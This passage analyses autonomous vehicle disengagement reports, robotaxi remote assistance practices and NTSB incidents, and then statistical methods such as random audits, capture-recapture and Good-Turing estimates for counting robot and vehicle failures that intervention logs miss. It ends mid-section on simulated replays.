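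Three student workers labelled each word in a set of descriptions as part of a cause, part of an effect or neither. In "driver disengagement due to planning discrepancy", for example, the first two words are the effect and the last two are the cause. The researchers then trained a language model to apply these labels. It had an F1 score of 0.90, and a version that also sorted causes into nine categories scored 0.75. For the 9,511 disengagements in their analysis of who took over and why, the causes break down as follows.

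| Category of cause | Started by the system | Started by the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 322 | 998 |
| Localisation and mapping | 106 | 221 |
| Planning | 775 | 1,423 |
| Control | 71 | 2,291 |
| System in general | 429 | 560 |
| Test driver, such as discomfort | 0 | 1,534 |
| Other drivers and vehicles | 1 | 337 |
| Environment | 38 | 185 |
| Other | 8 | 212 |
| **Total** | **1,750** | **7,761** |

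Drivers started 82% of these disengagements. About 76% of the causes belong to the first five categories, which describe parts of the car's own system. Only 6% concern the environment or other road users, where a triggering condition would be easiest to find. Outside circumstances may have contributed to more disengagements than that, because a perception error usually involves something the car failed to perceive, and a company that writes only "perception discrepancy" leaves out what it was.

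*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) found only 312 different descriptions for the 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports from 21 manufacturers. The descriptions were repetitive because each company generally used its own templates.

Ward used software to represent each of the 312 texts as a mixture of ten topics, based on which words tend to occur together. The *k*-means algorithm then grouped texts with similar mixtures into eight clusters, which Ward named after looking at their most common words. The largest cluster, "safety protocol deviations", covers 3,566 disengagements, or 54% of the total. Ward attributes 1,926 of these to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan, and concludes that self-driving cars need better decision-making.

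The clusters may reflect how companies write as much as how their cars fail. In the cluster Ward calls "complex navigation difficulties", the most common words include "pedal", "pressed" and "velocity", which describe how the driver took over. The link between bad predictions and bad motion plans could also come from a template that mentions both. If one company used that template for hundreds of disengagements, the count would show how often an employee chose it but provide little independent evidence of a common weakness.

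The same problem affects statistical tests. Zhang and colleagues report a highly significant relationship between who started a disengagement and its cause, but their test treats all 9,511 disengagements as independent. They found only 377 distinct causes, so the p-value is probably too low.

### Disengagements that ended in crashes

Companies also had to report every crash, so researchers can study takeovers that didn't prevent one. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, examined 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement shortly before it. They turned each crash report into a sequence of events, such as "car stops, another vehicle hits it". A disengagement appeared in 41 of the sequences, and in 68% of those the collision was the next event.

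Song and colleagues then looked up the 41 disengagements in the DMV's disengagement reports and sorted their causes.

| Cause of the disengagement | Number |
|---|---|
| Driver's precaution | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement of the car | 3 |
| Planned as part of a test | 2 |
| Driver's error | 1 |

They attributed none of the 41 to a problem with perception, hardware or software. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the car's own system accounts for three-quarters of disengagements. The results may differ because the two groups of events are different. Most disengagements don't lead to a crash (an earlier study found one crash for every 178), and those that do tend to involve another road user hitting the test car.

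The categories also weaken this result. "Driver's precaution" describes why the driver acted but not what the car was doing. A driver might take over as a precaution because the car hasn't detected a cyclist, which would be a perception problem. An "unwanted movement" probably has a software or hardware cause too. The technology may therefore have contributed to crashes among the 41 cases, even though the reports didn't list it as a cause.

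Some of the 41 disengagements were missing from the disengagement reports even though a crash followed, so Song and colleagues took their causes from the crash reports. A company could have had a legitimate reason to leave out a planned disengagement. In the other 127 crashes, nobody took over before the collision, so a search of disengagement reports alone would miss them all. In many of these, another vehicle hit a stopped car from behind, so they aren't necessarily failures.

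### Why the rate is a poor measure of safety

Critics argue that disengagement rates depend on too many things besides the car. The most obvious is the route, since the mileage figures don't separate freeways from city streets.

Zhang and colleagues describe a study of reports up to 2018 as finding that drivers were more likely to start a disengagement on streets than on freeways. If so, the automated systems started a smaller share of the disengagements on streets, but they may still have disengaged more often per mile there. Ward describes the same study as finding that the systems were less likely to disengage on streets, and makes the questionable suggestion that city driving presents fewer unforeseen challenges.

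Drivers also differ in how readily they take over. If two companies test identical cars on identical roads, the one that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements, and its tests may well be safer. According to Ward, a study of the reports up to 2019 found that automatic disengagements fell as companies gained experience, but manual ones remained common. Ward sees this as a sign that people still lacked trust in the cars. It could equally mean that the cars kept making mistakes they couldn't detect.

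The companies rank differently by crash rate than by disengagement rate. Zoox's cars disengaged about five times as often per mile as Cruise's in 2017–2019, but Song and colleagues calculate 67 crashes per million test miles for Cruise and 40 for Zoox over the slightly longer period from 2015 to 2019. Pony AI had the lowest crash rate of the four companies, at 10 per million miles, but only the third-lowest disengagement rate. These comparisons are weak because Zoox had only four crashes and Pony AI two, and other drivers caused many of the crashes. Still, they don't support the idea that cars with fewer disengagements are safer.

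Companies could also use simulation to decide which takeovers to report. Suppose two companies each record 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. One reports them all, a rate of 1 per thousand miles. The other replays each takeover in simulation, finds that 20 would have ended in a collision and reports only those, a rate of 0.2 per thousand miles. The second company may have learned more about its cars, but the two published rates aren't comparable. The new rules require companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", though companies can still disagree about what counts as a failure.

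### Sorting eight actual entries

A defender of the reports could accept all these objections and still argue that individual entries are useful. Companies have to count takeovers consistently for us to rank them, but not for us to find conditions that might trigger failures. One clear description of a car braking for steam from a manhole is enough to suggest a test, even if the company left out half of its other takeovers. The old rule asked for this kind of detail, in language a non-technical person could understand.

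The eight entries below test this reply. The first six come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from Ward. An entry counts as a condition if it describes something outside the car's system that may have triggered the problem, and as an internal fault if it identifies a malfunction or abnormal state inside the system.

| Entry | Description | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| EasyMile, November 2020, street | The software detected a collision hazard ahead and triggered an emergency stop | Condition, but very vague |
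| Apple, June 2019, street | "Motion planning timed out" | Internal fault |
| Uber, March 2018, street | "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" | Unusable |
| Waymo, September 2017, highway | "Disengage for a software discrepancy" | Unusable |
| Tesla, October 2016, freeway | "Follower Output Invalid" | Internal fault |
| Volkswagen, June 2015, no location | "Planner not ready" | Internal fault |
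| Unnamed company, 2023 | Driver judged the car too close to the lane boundary; "object, lane detection or other issue"; dry road, good weather | Unusable |
| Unnamed company, 2023 | Car went into a fallback state immediately after the driver engaged the system | Internal fault |

Four of the entries describe internal faults, three are unusable and one describes a condition. Some of these judgements are debatable. Waymo's entry could count as an internal fault, but "software discrepancy" is so broad that an engineer would learn almost nothing from it. The entry about the lane boundary describes the car's behaviour and rules out rain, but its stated cause includes nearly every other possibility.

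None of the eight entries has enough detail to set up a test of a triggering condition. EasyMile's comes closest, but it doesn't identify the hazard, which could have been a child, a parked van or a drifting plastic bag. The vehicle may not have done anything wrong, since an emergency stop is the right response to a real hazard. The internal faults may also have had outside triggers. Apple's motion planner could have run out of time because there were too many objects to consider at a crowded junction, but the entry doesn't mention the traffic.

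The dates and locations add little. A location given as "Street" could be almost anywhere in a city. The date on Waymo's entry, 1 September 2017, may stand for the whole month, because companies then had to report only monthly totals.

Researchers chose these entries to illustrate the data, so they can't show what share of all reports is usable. But Anderberg and Olsson, cited by Ward, ran into the same problem when they tried to turn a larger set of reports, up to 2022, into virtual test scenarios. They found the data very repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct what had happened. The defense of the reports is therefore right in principle, but companies rarely wrote descriptions detailed enough to support it. The companies' own recordings could fill in the missing details. Bloomfield and colleagues note that someone with access to the test logs could determine the underlying causes,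 which are missing from the public data.

Under the new form, Uber's precautionary takeover would probably not be reported, because the description mentions no system failure. Apple's entry would be listed as code 1, "software issue", on the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*. Other codes cover weather, construction and the actions of other road users, and a company must enter all that apply. Code 1 is even less specific than "motion planning timed out", but the entry would include a time and coordinates. An engineer could use these to see whether the planner kept failing at the same junction, and compare the times with weather records or a map of roadworks.

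The DMV can also ask the company for sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before a failure, which might show what the car faced when the trouble began. But the new mileage reports give only monthly totals for each car, so an engineer still couldn't tell whether a junction had many failures because it was difficult or because the cars drove through it often.

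## Remote assistance for robotaxis without a driver

A driverless robotaxi has no safety driver to take over. When its software is uncertain, the car sends a request to a remote assistance centre, where an assistant handles it and then moves on to a request from another car. This arrangement is robot-gated, meaning that the car initiates the requests, so the log of requests leaves out mistakes that the car makes confidently.

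Most of what outsiders know about these requests comes from companies' letters to US senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office summarised the replies in a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### What remote staff can do

Aurora designed its driverless trucks so that nobody can drive them remotely. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck sends a request when human judgement would help, such as at an unusual road closure, and follows the reply only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's remote agents also give only advice, but Tesla's operators can drive the car if everything else has failed.

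| | Aurora | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a session | The truck | The car | The car or a rider |
| What staff can do | Give information or advice | Answer questions and suggest paths | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems |
| Remote driving | Impossible by design | Never used in service | Last resort; starts at 2 mph or less, with a limit of 10 mph |
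| What the company logs | The session, from when a specialist opens the software | Every interaction between agent and car | All remote actions in a session |
| Routine review | Recorded sessions, to improve the product | Regular audits | Weekly audits of selected sessions |
| Review after a crash | Safety analysis if a session was active | A US team collects photos, police reports and sensor logs | Relevant remote assistance data |

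Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training, according to Ryan McNamara's letter for Waymo.

All three companies log their sessions, but the logs alone may not show what triggered the request. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the software, after the truck has sent its request. The start of the problem would be in the truck's own data, so an engineer would need to link the two records.

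A company that reviews only selected sessions can also miss rare conditions. If a dangerous condition occurs in ten sessions and the company audits a random 2% of all sessions, the chance that it audits none of the ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

If an agent gave bad advice, the engineer would also want to see the images the agent saw. May Mobility told Markey that after a session ends it doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to agents, although it does record their screens. The images agents see are always slightly out of date. Waymo's median delay in each direction is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. A vehicle at 35 mph travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds, so even an agent advising a stopped robotaxi sees the surrounding traffic where it was a moment earlier.

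### A request is not a failure

McNamara writes that Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) contacts an agent when more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". The car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checks on whether the car is clean or occupied.

In the earlier probability model, *f* is high by design, so the number of requests is poor evidence of how often the car would have failed alone. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests about objects in the road. The cars resolve 850 before anyone answers. In another 120, the agent confirms what the car was already planning to do, and in 30 the answer changes the plan. An engineer looking for triggering conditions would learn most from those 30, though some of the changes may have been for the worse. The 850 are also useful because the car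 continued by itself, so the recording shows how its own decision turned out, which a takeover would have hidden.

A remote assistance session can also begin after the event being studied. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car braked but hit a nine-year-old who ran out from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The girl reported minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says that a remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. A search of the agent's sessions would find the collision, but the events that led to it came before the session. McNamara says that requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time, so the same would be true of most sudden events.

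Motional provides the only breakdown by situation in the letters. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual static obstacles, but that share has since fallen to about 6%. Motional attributes the drop to improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This is probably right, but the share could also have fallen because other interactions increased. If Motional's cars originally had 90 interactions about obstacles and 10 about other things over a given distance, a 6% share could mean that interactions about obstacles fell to fewer than one while the others stayed the same, or that the others rose to about 1,400 while those about obstacles stayed the same. The second explanation is far-fetched, but only the number of interactions per mile could rule it out or show how much the total had fallen.

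### Seven companies, no frequencies

Markey asked how often companies use remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. His office reports that all seven companies declined to disclose the frequency. The companies gave different reasons in their letters, and some gave none.

| Company | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are proprietary |
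| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, isn't comparable between companies and could mislead; the figures are confidential |
| Motional | None |
| Nuro | Details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or disclose confidential information |
| Tesla | Omits the question, but says that some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | The raw number is not material to understanding performance, and the data are trade secrets that would help competitors |
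| Zoox | None |

May Mobility and Waymo are right that the raw number of requests could mislead, since a cautious car that often asks for help could be safer than one that rarely does. Markey also asked how often the human's input changed the car's plan, which would have largely dealt with this problem, but Waymo treats that figure as a trade secret too. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but not by how much. The fall could also come from a change in when the software asks for help, as with the delivery robots in Seoul.

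Outsiders might try to estimate the frequency from the number of staff. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. The distance between sessions is then:

miles per session = weekly miles × seconds per session / (agents × seconds in a week × share of time busy)

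If sessions last 30 seconds and agents are always busy, 70 agents can handle about 1.4 million sessions a week, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The 30 seconds is an assumption, since McNamara says only that an interaction typically lasts seconds. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Average session | Agents always busy | Busy a quarter of the time | Busy 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
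| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 3.8 miles | 19 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 11 miles | 57 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 45 miles | 227 miles |

The same staffing could therefore mean about ten sessions per ride or one session in every 23 rides. The first column is unrealistic, because requests would pile up if no agent were ever free, and Waymo says the average request gets advice within seconds. Waymo also needs staff for busy periods and for work such as responding to collisions. The true number of sessions could be far below the ceiling of one per 2.8 miles.

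The ceiling applies only to sessions that take up an agent's time, not to requests. If a car resolves the problem before an agent opens its request, the request takes no staff time, so there could be any number of such requests.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, but it then passed the bus.

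1. Three other vehicles passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the bus.
2. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind followed.

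There was no crash, but Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait for a bus with its signals on. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No".

The car responded correctly at first and passed the bus illegally only after an agent gave it a wrong answer. The trigger therefore seems to be a combination of a bus with active signals, software that was uncertain about them and an agent who misjudged them. A catalogue entry that said only "school bus with active signals" would leave out the last two. The pass would probably not have happened if the agent had answered "Yes", but the NTSB's account doesn't show what the car would have done if it had received no answer.

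The case also casts doubt on the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The claim may be more reliable when the advice is a suggested path, because the car can check the path against what its sensors detect. In a video published by Waymo, a car delays taking a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist who is about to cross it. But a car asks whether a bus has active signals because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has less basis for rejecting the answer.

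Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines. The bus was already signalling when the car stopped and sent its question to the agent, so images delayed by a fraction of a second would still have shown the signals. The agent may have misread the image or had a poor view of the bus, and the recording should help investigators tell which.

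In a simple log, this session could look like a success, because the car sent a question, received an answer, moved on and hit nothing. The NTSB used video evidence, and the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms.

The Austin school district documented 19 such incidents during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo said it had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The January case came after the update, as did another pass in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had occurred since the update.

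The recall concerned a defect that could make cars pass buses after first slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The car on East Oltorf Street did the same, so someone who had only the video could easily have blamed the software. The record of the question and answer reveals the agent's part. It would be equally wrong to assume, without seeing their records, that remote advice explains the other incidents.

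Even accurate agents can make the outcome worse if the cars would have made fewer mistakes without them. Suppose cars request advice about 300 school buses and would have wrongly passed 10 of them without it. If agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time and the cars always follow it, the cars will wrongly pass 15. A company could measure this for a real fleet by counting the errors that agents and the car's unaided software each make on the same recordings of stopped buses.

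### Crashes with a remote operator in control

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that a newsletter searched the crash reports companies file with NHTSA and, by late November 2026, had found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

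Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three.

| Date and city | Why the car needed help | What the remote operator hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb, at 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade, at 9 mph |
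| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope, at 2 mph |

All three speeds are within Tesla's 10 mph limit, and the Houston crash caused only minor damage. In the first two cases, the car carried a safety monitor but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The monitor requested help both times. In its March 2026 letter, Tesla says that remote assistance begins only when the car or a rider requests it, which doesn't cover how these two sessions began.

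Electrek describes a pattern in which the car gets stuck, a person takes over and the person crashes. It adds that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which was inevitable because crash reports don't include interventions that ended well. Five crashes would be alarming if Tesla's operators had driven stuck cars 50 times, but much less so if they had done it 50,000 times, mostly without trouble. Tesla doesn't disclose how many times they have done it, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

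The reports are also easy to misread. In two of the five, the remote operator appears only in the written description, not in the field for the type of driver, so a search of that field would find only three of the crashes. Tesla marked its automated system as engaged in all five. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, a copy of the January report, lists the system as "Verified Engaged" although, according to the description, the teleoperator had taken over. An engineer who relied on that entry would attribute the operator's steering to the policy. Tesla also withheld the written descriptions from the public until May 2026. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified.

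Each of these crashes needs two entries in a catalogue of triggering conditions, one for what stopped the car, such as the dead-end road, and one for what the operator failed to avoid, such as the hidden stump. The two could have unrelated causes. For example, a policy that handles dead ends would not help an operator who can't see a stump.

A chain at a car park entrance is a more promising candidate condition, based on two crashes that, in Electrek's account, involved no remote operator. In September 2025, a Tesla turned into a car park entrance in Austin and hit a metal chain. In May 2026, another did the same in Dallas, where the chain was thin and blocked the entrance. This condition is specific enough to test by comparing an entrance with a chain, an identical entrance without one and an entrance with a thicker barrier. A log of remote requests would probably not have suggested this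 test, because a car that doesn't detect a chain would not request help with it.

### Robots and robotaxis compared

Robotaxis and other robots both send requests to remote staff, but their logs differ in what they can show.

| | Robots | Driverless robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the intervention | A watching person in many laboratories; increasingly the robot in commercial fleets | Usually the car; sometimes a rider or, in Tesla's early service, a safety monitor |
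| Exposure data | Laboratories can count every attempt; companies publish deliveries or distance at most | Companies publish fleet mileage, but not how often cars meet a given condition |
| Severity | Often a dropped or broken object, but burns and blows are possible | Often minor damage, but serious injury and death are possible |
| Ability to stop safely | Depends on what the robot is holding or doing | Often good at low speed; poor in a lane of a fast road |
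| Task variety | Many tasks, objects and movements | One main task on many kinds of road |
| Public access | Research papers and selected company figures | Crash reports and federal investigations, but no request logs |

The school bus case is relevant to other robots because any robot that acts on a person's answer can act on a wrong one. Suppose the kitchen arm requests help to determine whether a clear bottle is empty. If the operator wrongly says yes because the camera shows clear plastic poorly, the arm may grip the bottle too lightly and drop it. The log should therefore contain the question, the answer, the images the operator saw and what the robot did next. It should also separate requests that the robot resolved alone from those in which a person changed its plan.

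A robot arm can't always wait as long for an answer as a robotaxi can, because stopping often doesn't make the arm safe. The kitchen arm has to request help before it closes the gripper on a bottle of hot tea, since an answer would come too late once the bottle had begun to tip. A monitor that sends requests early enough for a robotaxi could send them too late for the arm, and the robot's log would need finer time resolution to show the difference.

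Mileage is of little use for most other robots, since a robot arm doesn't travel and a humanoid can spend an hour at one counter. Evaluating them requires a count of attempts for each task and object.

Traffic law also provides a definition of robotaxi failure that doesn't depend on the company. Passing the school bus in Austin was illegal even though nobody was hurt, so the school district could count such passes without Waymo's data. No law governs how a robot arm should handle a bottle of tea, so outsiders can't count the arm's failures this way.

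## Measuring what the logs leave out

The company that runs a kitchen arm can estimate the arm's missed failures and unneeded interventions by looking beyond the takeover log, though outsiders may be unable to count its failures. Most of the estimation methods come from ecology, medicine and software testing, and few people have tried them on robot or vehicle logs.

### Checking episodes that nobody touched

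The simplest method is a random audit. An engineer picks episodes at random from those without an intervention, and a reviewer checks how each one went. In the earlier example of slips hidden from the camera, operators intervened in 27 of 400 attempts, and the other 373 contained about 96 failures. A reviewer who checks 100 of the 373 should find about 26 failures, which gives this estimate:

missed failures = 26 / 100 × 373 ≈ 97

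The 95% range is roughly 70 to 130, so even its low end is far above the 27 entries in the log. The audit also puts an upper limit on *s*, the chance that operators intervene when the robot would fail. Even if all 27 interventions were needed, the operators caught only 27 of about 124 failures, or 22%.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. Someone who watches the same video as the operator will miss the same slips, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as gripper force or the state of the cups afterwards. Automatic success checks can't fully replace a person. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of such checks in simulated benchmarks, describes software that marks a run as successful when the robot hasn't followed the instruction, or rejects a valid way of doing the task. Kim and colleagues point out that unsafe behaviour can persist in a task that nominally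 succeeds, so the reviewer should also watch the whole episode.

The sample must contain only episodes in which no person intervened. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that takeovers can obscure policy failures unless records distinguish human from autonomous control. If a person corrects a missed grasp and the robot then finishes alone, the episode still counts as assisted.

Random audits are weakest for rare failures. If one in 1,000 episodes without human intervention contains a missed failure, a sample of 100 of these episodes has about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

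No one seems to have published a random audit of untouched episodes from a robot or vehicle intervention log. The nearest example is in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its software, SimuGuard, flags errors in simulated physics, such as a can that shoots out of a basket after the robot places it there. People checked flagged episodes and random samples of 50, 50 and 100 unflagged ones. The unflagged samples contained one missed error in total. Even the sample of 100, which contained none, is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%.

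### Weighting by the chance of selection

A reviewer will find more failures by concentrating on suspicious episodes, but the sample no longer represents the whole log. Weighting each reviewed episode by one divided by its chance of selection corrects for this. Suppose the gripper's force reading dropped suddenly in 73 of the 373 untouched attempts. The reviewer checks all 73 and a random 30 of the other 300.

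| Force reading | Untouched episodes | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop | 73 | 73 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| No sudden drop | 300 | 30 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

The total estimate is 100, close to the true 96. Without the weights, 64 failures in 103 reviewed episodes would suggest 232.

*Body and Soul* used this kind of weighting on known failures. It labelled 193 of 893 failed runs by a policy working alone, taking up to 50 from each of five task groups. It then weighted each group by its number of failures and estimated that 43% of failures involved a poor decision, such as choosing the wrong object. It labelled 45 runs a second time, and 38 of the 44 that received a definite label got the same one as before. Reviewers' judgement therefore adds uncertainty that sampling error doesn't include.

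The main weakness of weighting is that a few episodes can dominate the result. One more failure among the 30 would have raised the estimate by 10. Weighting also can't account for episodes that had no chance of selection, such as those a laboratory has deleted. But the engineer knows the weights, having chosen the chances of selection. In the correction for selective labels, by contrast, the chance that a run reaches its end depends on the operators' habits and has to be estimated.

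Prediction-powered inference can make a small audit more precise by using a monitor's labels for every episode. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of the 373 untouched attempts, or 21.4%. In the 100 that a person reviews, the monitor flags 21 and the person finds 26 failures, so the monitor's rate is 5 percentage points too low. Adding 5 points gives an estimated failure rate of 26.4%, or about 99 failures. The gain in precision depends on how often the monitor and the reviewer agree. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to evaluating robot policies, combining a few real trials with many simulated ones, but does not apply it to intervention logs.

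### Two observers and the failures neither saw

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many in a second catch have marks. This is capture-recapture. For a robot, the two catches can be two people's lists of failures. Suppose the operator flags 120 failures, a reviewer working separately flags 90, and 60 are on both lists. The operator flagged two-thirds of the reviewer's failures. If the operator also flagged two-thirds of all failures, the total is:

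120 × 90 / 60 = 180

Together the two people flagged 150 different failures, so both missed about 30. To make this estimate, the company has to match the two lists failure by failure. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which considers pairs of inspectors, notes that the method needs the number of defects both found.

The method assumes that the observers are independent. A reviewer who sees the takeover in the video knows what the operator thought, so each clip should end before the takeover, and some clips of episodes without a takeover should end at similar points. False alarms also distort the estimate. If 20 of the operator's 120 flags were false alarms that the reviewer correctly rejected, the estimate should have been 150.

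The main weakness is that both people can miss the same failures. If neither can see into the gripper, another 100 slips hidden there would appear on neither list, and the estimate would still be 180 when the true total was 280. The estimate can be too low even if every failure is visible to at least one of them, because failures that are obvious to one person tend to be obvious to the other.

| Type of failure | Failures | Operator flags | Reviewer flags | Both flag |
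|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Subtle | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 90 | 75 |

Here the formula gives 120 × 90 / 75 = 144 failures, which would mean the two people together missed 9, but they actually missed 65.

No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to robot takeovers or vehicle disengagements. The closest is Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which covers AI software agents. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that passed on log records, then used the surviving records to estimate how many actions the agents had taken. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro set aside another 23 because of problems with the runs themselves. If all of those counted as misses, the result would no longer clearly meet the study's 90% target.)

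That success depended on a different kind of record, the final state of the agents' environment. With only the two activity logs, which often lost records at the same time, the interval was correct in 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more records of actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of correct intervals fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so the problem was not visible in the output.

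For the kitchen arm, a count of broken cups and spills at the end of each shift would be a comparable record. It would probably help more than a second person watching the same video, because it would include cups broken in slips the camera missed.

### Kinds of failure still to come

A company may also want to know how complete its catalogue is. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen:

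chance of a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events

If 12 of 150 labelled events are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 12 / 150, or 8%. This is how often an event would be new if we removed each one in turn and compared it with the other 149. If the robot has one logged event per 20 tasks, it should produce a new kind about once every 250 tasks.

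A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will appear in a further batch of events. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that it works well for batches up to the size of the existing sample but can become unstable beyond that. With *t* as the size of the new batch divided by the size of the existing log:

new kinds = t × (kinds seen once) − t² × (kinds seen twice) + t³ × (kinds seen three times) − …

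Suppose 12 kinds have occurred once, 8 twice, 4 three times and all others at least ten times. For the next 75 events, *t* is 0.5, and the formula gives 6 − 2 + 0.5, or about 4.5 new kinds.

ISO 21448 addresses a similar quantity. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes the standard's aim that the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour should be "sufficiently small". But the 8% covers only logged events, many of which may not be hazardous, and it excludes kinds of failure that never provoke an intervention. The robot could make thousands of slips without changing the estimate if operators never noticed them. An engineer could include some of these by applying the formula to failures found in a random audit.

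Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the same calculation for deciding when to release software. The result is an upper bound only on average, though they describe it as a cautious one. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A company that wants a safety margin should therefore add one to the estimate.

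The estimate must count encounters. If it counted catalogue entries, with one entry per condition, every kind of failure would look unique and the estimate would be 100%. Repeated takeovers within one encounter must also be merged, or the estimate will be too low. An arm that fumbles one strange bottle four times would otherwise make that kind of failure look familiar, even though the arm encountered it only once.

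The answer also depends on how finely one sorts the events. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied Good-Turing methods to data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 categories and raised the estimated share of situations with too little data. A log that separates "clear bottle under a lamp" from "clear bottle in daylight" will likewise seem less complete than one that records only "bottle".

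There seem to be no published Good-Turing estimates for robot interventions or vehicle disengagements, though road safety researchers have used related ideas. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a data set needs before it probably includes every category above a given frequency. If one category makes up 1% of scenarios, 299 random recordings have a 95% chance of including it. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a blog post, proposes tracking how often test vehicles meet something their designers hadn't anticipated, using disengagements as one source of data. It stresses that this works only if people are really looking for surprises. Even then, rare triggering events may be so numerous that finding enough of them costs too much, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving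 Car Deployment* (2020) warns.

### Replaying the scene without the takeover

Unneeded interventions are already in the log, but an engineer has to work out which ones they are. One way is to simulate what would have happened without them, as Schwall and colleagues did for Waymo's disengagements. Their simulations, which cover 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators in 2019, had four steps:

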